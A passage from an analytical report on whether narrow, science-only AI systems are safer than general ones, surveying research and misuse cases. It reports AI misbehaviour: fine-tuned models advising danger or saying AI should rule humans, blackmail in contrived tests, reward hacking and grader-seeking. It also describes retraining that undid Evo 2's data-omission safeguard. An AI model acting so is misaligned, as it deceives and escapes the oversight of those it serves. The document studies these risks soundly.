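Imitation lowered the CoQA score to 1.7%, but it may not be the better method, because a low score after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning tends to hide a model's abilities instead of removing them, so a little more training brings them back.

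Training a narrow system from scratch avoids this problem but may create another. In the synthetic task that Michaud and colleagues used, networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of problems to learn a narrow skill, because that skill was built from easier ones. If designing enzymes depends on general reasoning in this way, a system may have to become fairly broad before it can become very good at designing them. That breadth need not include social skill, since the easier problems could come from mathematics and physics.

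### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Training on one task can change how a model behaves on others even if it teaches the model no new skills. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions with dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over humans. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class, so the change depended partly on the apparent intention behind the code.

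One explanation is that a language model can imitate many kinds of character, and training on secretly flawed code makes it more likely to imitate a malicious one. OpenAI researchers supported this by finding patterns of internal activity associated with such characters, and they largely reversed the change by training the model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour. Other researchers have argued for a compatible explanation, that a model learns a general tendency to be harmful more easily than a tendency to be harmful about only one subject.

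The size of the effect is open to dispute. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only about 6% of the time on a wider set. It is also unclear how often a model that gives such answers in short conversations would act on them over a long project.

Reward hacking may spread in a similar way. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models that learn to cheat at tasks could go on to deceive people, sabotage research or carry out cyberattacks. Good behaviour can spread too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction. The traits improved in subjects the training had not covered. The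 results were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

If the explanation based on characters is right, fine-tuning a general model on chemistry could change the model's conduct in unexpected ways, because it still contains everything it learned about good and bad people. A system trained from scratch on molecules would have no human characters to imitate, so it could not become malicious that way, though it could still learn to exploit flaws in its tests.

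Removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data does not reliably rid a general model of unwanted traits. Engels and Nanda (2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*) studied such traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. Both traits came largely from the "teacher", the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The teacher's remaining answers evidently still passed on the traits, though Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data were responsible.

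Developers of a science-only system would face this problem if they used a general model to write its training data, as MIRI's proposal to extract facts from medical papers might require. Engels and Nanda mention subliminal learning, in which a model acquires traits from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the traits. It occurs when both models started training from the same initial parameters, so developers could reduce this particular risk by starting the scientific system from different ones.

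Another approach is to let a model learn unwanted behaviour in a part that developers can remove. In GRAFT, a method from Hu and colleagues, a monitor flags attempts that cheat, and training confines what the model learns from them to a designated set of parameters. Deleting these parameters afterwards can prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. A developer might try the same with knowledge of people. But Hu and colleagues have so far tested GRAFT only on cheating, in small models with simple monitors. Knowledge of people is probably much more entangled than cheating is with the abilities a developer would want to keep.

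### Varied training and reward-seeking

Narrow training may have another advantage, which does not depend on the system being ignorant of people. It might make the system less likely to become a reward seeker, meaning one that aims for whatever its grader scores highly instead of doing the intended task. This argument comes from a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning, set out in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, and seeking reward is such a strategy.

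A related account gives the basic mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of a trait follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the factor by which training makes that response more or less common, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Cov, the covariance, is positive if responses with the trait tend to have a higher *w*.

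Suppose a model plans enzyme experiments, and 20% of its responses include reasoning about how the grader works. For simplicity, suppose *w* equals a response's score. If responses with this reasoning score 0.6 on average and the others score 0.5, the covariance is 0.016 and the average score is 0.52. The trait's frequency therefore rises by about 3 percentage points, to 23%. After ten rounds it would be about 61%, although nobody chose to reward it. Soubki and colleagues call this process hitchhiking.

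The variety of training subjects matters because a habit that is useful in only one subject spreads only when training covers that subject. In a hypothetical example, each round of training on enzymes makes an enzyme-specific trick 1.3 times as common relative to other approaches, while each round on any subject makes reasoning about the grader 1.2 times as common. The table shows how much each gains over ten rounds.

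| Training | Gain for a subject-specific trick | Gain for reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds on enzymes | 13.8 times | 6.2 times |
| One round on each of ten subjects | 1.3 times | 6.2 times |

The model mostly learns about enzymes in the first case and about graders in the second. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency of such reasoning multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor, following a power law.

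The case for narrow training here concerns a system's goals more than its social skills. The framework gives reason to worry about training like that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which covered hundreds of domains at once. A system trained only to predict protein shapes would be at the other extreme. A domain-specific scientific superintelligence could fall between the two, because mastering all of chemistry might require training on hundreds of different tasks. Narrow training could also make subject-specific cheating more common, such as designing bacteria that behave well only for the length of a test. Such cheating would be less likely to carry over to other situations, but it could still be dangerous.

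The evidence that the equations describe how traits spread is better than the evidence for the prediction that varied training produces reward seekers. Apollo Research checked its framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups, and Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the traits of language models during training. Whether varied training produces reward seekers depends on how often reasoning about the grader increases reward in real training, and on how common that reasoning is to begin with.

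Studies of reward-seeking itself have had mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Both studies compared a model before and after more training, so neither tested the prediction about variety. To do that, researchers would have to train several copies of one model for the same length of time on different numbers of subjects.

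### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have tested theory of mind or persuasion in a model trained only on scientific or synthetic data. That leaves the central claim of premise 3 untested, although the existing studies suggest how to test it.

Researchers could train one model on general text, a second on scientific papers, a third on facts extracted from those papers and a fourth on computer-generated problems in mathematics and physics. They would need to compare models that were equally good at some scientific task. Otherwise, a low score on a social test might only mean that a model was weak overall.

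The social test should not require conversation, because the fourth model could not hold one. Slater and colleagues' tasks, in which people and objects move between rooms, would be easy to rewrite in symbols. Each task could have a matching version that does not involve minds. For example, a backup file that records the laptop's position only when the laptop is connected might replace Olivia's belief about where it is. A model that solved both versions would have a general ability to keep track of outdated information. If it solved only the backup version, it would lack an ability specific to reasoning about people.

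This would cover only one part of theory of mind. Researchers could use MindGames to test whether a model asks what its target wants before trying to persuade them, and run trials with human listeners to measure how persuasive the models that can write are. They could then retrain each model on ordinary conversations and record how much text it needed to catch up with the general model, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. If a few hundred training steps were enough, the model's original ignorance would offer little protection against anyone with access to its parameters.

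Repeating these experiments with increasingly capable models would be the most informative step. If MIRI is right that a medical AI would eventually infer the wider world, the gap should start to shrink as the science-trained models get better at science, even without retraining. If the gap stayed the same size while their science improved greatly, premise 3 would be much more plausible.

The experiment needs a general model that is good enough at producing false beliefs to pass the test. The two Claude Haiku models that Slater and colleagues tested did so poorly that a science-only model could hardly do worse, so comparing it with a general model that weak would reveal nothing. The experiment therefore probably requires training several models far more capable than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

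## What specialised and general systems have achieved in science

Several AI systems that cannot hold a conversation already do scientific work that people cannot match. This is direct evidence on premise 2, that advancing a natural science does not require modelling or influencing people. How these systems compare with general ones is relevant to premise 5, that a science-only system would be useful enough for developers to build it instead of a general one.

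### Systems with no social skills

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called it the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date. AlphaFold 2, which became well known in 2020, starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and collects similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on measured structures uses this information to predict the position of each atom and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is.

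DeepMind later built specialised systems for other fields. GraphCast (2023) forecasts the world's weather ten days ahead in 40 six-hour steps, using each prediction to make the next. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures DeepMind tested. GNoME (2023) predicts whether a proposed crystal would be stable. AlphaProof (2024) writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

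| System | Training material | Output | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Measured protein structures and related sequences | The shape of a protein | Measuring structures, choosing proteins to study, developing drugs |
| GraphCast | About four decades of reconstructed global weather | A ten-day forecast | Running satellites and weather stations, issuing warnings |
| GNoME | Calculated energies of crystals | A list of crystals likely to be stable | Making the crystals and finding uses for them |
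| AlphaProof | Mathematical problems translated into Lean | Proofs that a computer can check | Choosing the problems and translating them |

These systems confirm premise 2 for finding results, but not for the work before and after. In her Center for Humane Technology interview, Javorsky credits AlphaFold's success to data as much as to AI. Scientists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank, so DeepMind had the pairs of sequences and structures it needed. Few other questions in biology have a comparable archive.

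GNoME proposed about 380,000 stable crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed its output in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. GNoME could learn about stability from calculations, but usefulness depends on what people want to make, which its training data did not cover.

### Protein science in late 2026

AlphaFold no longer leads its field, but the systems that overtook it are also specialised. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced that its system IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind to small molecules. In May, Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released ESMC, a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and ESMFold2, which predicts structures. Biohub also used its models to design proteins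 that bound to chosen targets in laboratory experiments. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that ESMFold2 has generated an atlas that greatly enlarges the known range of proteins. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced another open-source model that surpasses earlier ones on difficult design problems.

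ESMC, which Biohub calls a language model, is trained on amino acid sequences instead of text. It learns which sequences occur in nature, much as a chatbot learns which sentences people write. ESMC is therefore good evidence that a system can learn a great deal about biology and almost nothing about people.

Tetra-1 Preview, a newer competitor released by the start-up SimpleX in November 2026, is harder to classify because it combines written reasoning and protein structures in a single model. *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that it outperformed AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and the general model Claude Opus 5.5 in public tests on structures unlike any known ones and on complexes of several molecules. According to the article, general models trail here because they reason in text. They have to call a tool such as AlphaFold to work out a structure, and much of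 the detail about individual atoms is lost when the result comes back. Tetra-1 instead alternates between writing a step of reasoning and generating a structure.

Tetra-1 also lets biologists describe in words what they want a protein to be doing. This is useful because many proteins change shape as they work, while AlphaFold mostly gives users one default shape. But a model that can follow such requests has learned human language, and probably something about the people who use it. Tetra-1 is evidence that specialisation is still useful in protein science, but it is weaker evidence than ESMC that the best system can lack knowledge of people. If biologists prefer tools they can talk to, developers of specialised systems will have a commercial reason to add language even where the science does not need it.

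General models are already useful in the same field. One team used Claude to design an antibody against IgE, the molecule behind many food allergies. A laboratory can use both kinds of system, with a general model planning the project and calling a structure predictor when needed. The specialised systems' lead in late 2026 is therefore a reason to build them, but it doesn't provide what premise 5 requires, which is a reason to stop building general models.

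### Mathematics

Mathematics should suit a science-only system better than any other field, since a computer can generate the problems and check the answers. Specialised systems did lead in 2024, when AlphaProof and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and finished one point short of a gold medal. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* describes the AlphaGeometry systems as programs that prove results by deducing facts from the rules of geometry, guided by a learned model. People had to translate the contest problems into the formal language Lean for AlphaProof, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get nine hours in total.

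A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI used an experimental general reasoning model, and Google used a version of Gemini with extra training in mathematical reasoning. Both read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs in prose within the students' time limit. Even AlphaProof had depended partly on a general model, a version of Gemini that DeepMind used to translate about a million practice problems into Lean.

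In 2026 general models settled questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for every variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published a refutation, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude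 model had found without human input.

Another was the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, the line through its poles maps onto itself even though almost everything else moves. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operation on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space similarly maps some smaller closed space into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample found by an internal model. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

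Claude is a general model, so Anthropic's two results show that a general system can do first-rate mathematics, but not that its knowledge of people helped. The proofs concern algorithms and operators and do not depend on psychology. General models may have outperformed specialised ones because they can read the mathematical literature, or because companies spend far more on them. A purely mathematical system with the same budget might have done as well. These results therefore do not refute Premise 2 for mathematics.

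Premise 5 has less support. A company whose general model can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis has little commercial reason to build a separate mathematics system that cannot also write software or answer email. It would need some other reason, such as safety or a law.

### MAI-DxO, a "medical superintelligence"

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a medical system, is the most prominent system that its makers present as a domain-specific superintelligence. Microsoft announced it in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025). Later that year, Suleyman used it as his main example of systems that should be easier to contain than general ones.

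Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested diagnosis by language models on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals each finding only on request. If the published case lacks a test result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, so that a missing result does not give away which tests matter. A third model scores the diagnosis using a guide that doctors wrote.

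| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three MAI-DxO rows use o3, a general model. The system has o3 play five doctors who debate each step. One ranks the most likely diseases, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for errors. This procedure saved a good deal of money, but most of the accuracy came from o3. On its own, o3 beat the human doctors by almost 59 percentage points, and the most accurate version of MAI-DxO added about 7 more.

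MAI-DxO is narrow only in its use, and the o3 model inside it is the one that persuaded people in Moore and colleagues' experiments. Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to breadth, arguing that frontier models combine a generalist's range with specialists' depth. This breadth is within medicine, but it comes from a model trained on far more than medicine, so MAI-DxO is a poor example of what narrow systems can achieve.

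The comparison with doctors is also less favourable to the system than the headline suggests. The doctors averaged 20% and the best reached 41%, although Suleyman writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%". All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from searching online because the cases and their answers are there. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy object in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the doctors also had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, and that 21 people are too few for broad conclusions. The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores cover all 304, but this does not explain the gap, since the models did slightly better on the newest ones. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

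Diagnosis can require a model of human behaviour, as one case shows. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Knowing what a person craving alcohol might do helps in thinking of that question. A system with knowledge only of chemistry could have recognised the poison in a blood test, but would have had less reason to order the test.

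The gatekeeper also made the task easier than it would be on a ward. It answered the question about sanitiser directly, whereas a real patient might deny it out of shame. The test measures reasoning about disease without requiring the doctor to win a patient's trust, so it does not show how well a doctor, human or artificial, would do without social skills.

Microsoft may yet build a narrower system. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a frontier model that the company is developing with the Mayo Clinic specifically for healthcare, using the clinic's expertise and patient data. If the model starts from a general one, it will inherit that model's knowledge of people. If not, it will still learn about people from patient records. The partners eventually want it to support patients and consumers as well as clinicians.

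### Whether specialists should win

MAI-DxO and the mathematical results seem to favour breadth, but some researchers expect specialised systems to outperform general ones in the long run. Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues argue this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They argue that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that takes on many. Training on unrelated tasks can also make a model worse at each of them, because the tasks compete for its capacity. Their main example is AlphaFold. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either.

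The theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. But real problems often share structure, and according to the paper, training on several at once can help when they do. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, for example, practice at mathematics also improved planning and programming.

The argument also assumes roughly equal budgets. Specialisation makes better use of each dollar, but a general model with a much larger budget can still outperform a specialised one. Suppose one company spends $100 million on a protein model, while another spends $10 billion on a general model, divided evenly among 50 subjects. The general model gets $200 million worth of training on proteins, twice as much as the specialised model.

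Even if the argument is right, it does not show that an AI system superhuman in science would be unable to understand or persuade people. The paper allows that a general system could match a specialist by containing specialised parts, as some language models already do by sending each query to a subset of their parameters. Such a system would be efficient and still know about people. The paper also counts humans as specialists, because evolution fitted them for the tasks that mattered to survival. Dealing with other people was surely one of those tasks, so a system can be specialised in this sense and still be highly persuasive.

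Margarita Belova and colleagues at Princeton reach a similar position in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, based on concerns about energy use. They propose training small language models, typically with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on exercises generated from a formal map of one subject, such as a graph of medical facts and the relations between them. They think this would teach a model to reason in its subject, whereas training on text alone might only teach it to sound fluent. Only the models relevant to a question would run, which would save most of the energy that a giant general model uses.

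### The coordinator

A collection of specialised systems needs a way to choose which of them should answer a question. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* assigns this task to a small general-purpose language model. When asked to evaluate a new drug, the model splits the question into parts, sends them to systems specialised in law and biochemistry, and combines their answers.

To split a question well, the coordinator has to work out what the user wants. An investor who asks whether a drug is promising probably wants to know about patents and rivals, while a patient wants to know about side effects, and they may not say so. A coordinator that can tell them apart has a model of people, even if the specialists behind it do not. Belova and her colleagues expect that adding specialists and improving the coordinator would let the collection approach the breadth of artificial general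 intelligence. They present this as an advantage, but for someone who wants narrow systems for safety, the coordinator brings back much of what specialisation was supposed to leave out.

How much it brings back depends on how capable the coordinator has to be. MAI-DxO gives some reason to think a weak coordinator might be enough. Its fixed procedure raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, and the weaker models gained most, so a good procedure can make up for some lack of ability. But in MAI-DxO the same model both coordinates and diagnoses, so the result doesn't show how well a weak coordinator would manage strong specialists.

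Developers of general systems are moving towards the same design by connecting general models to specialist ones. A general model that calls AlphaFold, for example, is coordinating a specialist. Jumper has described the remaining problem as getting a machine that reads science to work with a superhuman structure predictor, and 机器之心 presents Tetra-1 as an answer to it. The two kinds of system have the same parts and differ mainly in how much the coordinator can do. That difference may not last, because a coordinator that misreads a request wastes the specialists' work, so its owner will want to improve it.

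A person could instead do the coordinating, as a chemist does when pasting a sequence into AlphaFold, but the work would be slower.

### What giving up general systems would cost

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano argued that people would restrict AI in this way only if two unlikely things both happened. First, the world would have to become very well coordinated, or a very well-coordinated group would have to take it over, because otherwise developers who accepted the restriction would lose to those who didn't. Second, all reasonable approaches to controlling AI would have to fail, because otherwise developers would have better options.

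Javorsky's argument about cancer suggests that the loss would be smaller than Christiano assumes, though she does not address him directly. She is a director at the Future of Life Institute and opposes the race to superintelligence, so she has a position to defend. She argues that medicine already has more intelligence than it can use. By some estimates medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, yet the number of new treatments reaching patients has stayed roughly flat. More than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people. Trials for diseases like cancer often have to follow patients for five or six years, and greater intelligence cannot shorten that period.

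In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo makes a related criticism of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who speculated that AI could shorten clinical trials to about a year by designing better drugs. Amodei's idea has some basis. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, who can be recruited sooner. But a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow patients for five years.

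Javorsky also argues that the AI tools now helping patients are mostly narrow. They read mammograms, predict whether a compound will be toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumour. Each works because somebody collected good data on that specific problem. She would fund more such data collection and cites the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about two decades.

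Her argument does not extend to every science. She accepts that more capable AI speeds up mathematics and physics, where the basic rules are known, whereas biology has no comparable rules to reason from. This difference is awkward for the science-only proposal. Developers could most easily keep information about people out of a system built for mathematics, but general ability helps there, and general models have taken the lead. Giving up general ability may sacrifice the least performance in medicine, where the data are full of information about people.

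The bottlenecks Javorsky describes also limit what a narrow system could achieve. People have to recruit patients, run trials and fix the incentives that leave promising antibiotics unsold, though a general system might help with some of these tasks. Javorsky wants AI to take over much of healthcare's administration, which by some estimates wastes 30% to 40% of spending, and a system that knew only chemistry could not do that work.

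Medical benefits alone would not determine what developers build. Javorsky puts spending on the race to superintelligence at more than $540 billion in 2026, about 75 times the annual budget of the US National Cancer Institute. Investors expect to recover that money partly by selling systems that write software, answer customers and do office work, so even someone certain that narrow tools would cure cancer just as quickly could still have a reason to build a general system.

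## Evidence on the misuse of specialised scientific systems

Misuse is the main reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that the dangers remaining in a science-only system are smaller or easier to manage. A malicious user already has a harmful purpose and some understanding of people, and may need only technical help.

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature is dual-use, meaning people can use it for harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that people could have had the benefits without the weapons. He argues that an AI that uncovers useful truths will also uncover closely related dangerous ones. Nielsen therefore thinks the main problem is the power AI gives to whoever or whatever directs it, and that the debate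 about whether people will keep control of AI misses this.

He writes about systems that outperform people in almost every field. But his argument does not depend on an AI's ability to understand or persuade anyone, so it applies equally to a system superhuman only in biology or physics. His greatest fear is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill more than 90% of humanity, though nobody knows of one.

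### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom considers the possibility of such a recipe in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

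The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
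- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop their research without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

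A simple calculation shows why the number of people who can use a weapon matters so much. Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. If *N* people can, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ᴺ.

The chance is 0.01% if 1,000 specialists have the ability, about 9.5% if a million people do, and more than 99.9% if 100 million do. An AI system can therefore increase the danger by giving more people the ability, even if it makes no one more malicious.

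The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, disputes the comparison of invention to random draws from an urn. He argues that inventions build on one another through testing and refinement, so researchers could map the possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anybody reaches them. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns that relying heavily on governance has its own dangers.

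History offers some support to both sides. Biologists recently foresaw that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might escape immune defences, and many of those working towards them publicly gave up the research. Ćirković has this kind of foresight in mind, although a detailed map of dangerous technologies would raise Szilard's dilemma again. On the other side, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes an American bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had considered inert added to the explosion.

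Nielsen accepts that institutions have usually coped with new dangers as they appeared, and he expects this to continue for a while, but he fears that AI will speed up discovery much more than lawmaking. In his 2026 essay he suggests asking how vulnerable the world is, instead of whether the hypothesis is true. That question is more useful for premise 4, because few people would call a system safe if it helped a small group kill 100,000 people, even though that harm falls far short of devastating civilisation.

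### Toxic molecules and new viruses

The best-known demonstration of misuse involved a drug-discovery model whose only information about people was what is toxic to them. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) set their company's model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than those agents.

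The researchers synthesised none of the molecules, so the predictions remain untested, and a poisoner would still have to obtain the ingredients and make them into the poison. But the result is a problem for premise 4. Designing safe medicines requires predicting toxicity, so developers cannot remove this knowledge from the model without making it worse at drug design.

King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) went further with viruses and tested their designs in a laboratory. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, they used two models trained on DNA, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design bacteriophages. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that resist antibiotics. The team, which first reported the work in 2025, generated thousands of genomes based on a well-studied virus with 11 genes, then made and tested nearly 300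 of them, of which 16 worked.

The working viruses differed from the original virus, and one used a protein from a distantly related virus to package its DNA. A mixture of the new viruses also quickly overcame two strains of bacteria that resisted the original, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not. A doctor treating an infection would want this ability, but it also illustrates Nielsen's point that people who learn to control a biological property for good purposes can often use the same control for bad ones.

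The study is much weaker evidence about human disease. As Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out, it does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. The researchers chose one of the smallest and best understood genomes in biology and relied heavily on their own expertise. For example, none of six widely used programs could find all 11 genes in the original virus, so the team had to write its own. They could also test hundreds of designs cheaply and safely on harmless bacteria, which is impossible for a virus that infects people.

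Biosecurity experts still want limits on future research of this kind. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University. They argue that nobody should use such training data to generate viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants.

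### How well Evo 2's missing data has protected it

The developers of Evo 2 had already taken a precaution of this kind. They trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this omission made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks. According to Nielsen, the model rates real human viruses as biologically implausible.

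The precaution has held up only partly. The developers released the model openly and warned that further training might undo the protection. Other researchers later showed that further training could restore some of the missing ability. In April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black reported in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, had repeated this in a weekend with help from an AI coding agent.

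The recovery was modest. The altered model became better at predicting the viruses in its new training data, but its improvement on other viruses could have been due to chance. Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk from Evo 2 low, because other public models already outperform it on some of the tasks that matter for misuse. They worry that developers might protect a much more capable model in the same way. The protection relied partly on retraining being difficult, and coding agents are making retraining easier.

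This result is also relevant to premise 3, because coding agents could make it just as easy to retrain an openly released science-only system on material about people.

### Assessments of biological design tools

Evo 2 is one of many such tools, and the most advanced vary a good deal in how dangerous they are. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an assessment of 57 leading tools by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They rated 13 tools "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning they need a closer look. The other 29 fell into neither group. RAND is now building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear.

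These ratings describe what a tool might help someone do, not what anyone has done with it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were often speculative and concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. The phage experiment and the work on Evo 2 have since provided firmer evidence of what specialised tools can do, but no evidence that anyone has caused harm with them.

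### A mathematical discovery with consequences for security

A purely mathematical discovery can threaten the security of banks, hospitals and armies, because most encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. Many of the planned replacements rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to solve problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. The cybersecurity news outlet The Record reports in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026, with results that an internal Claude model found. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice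 system.

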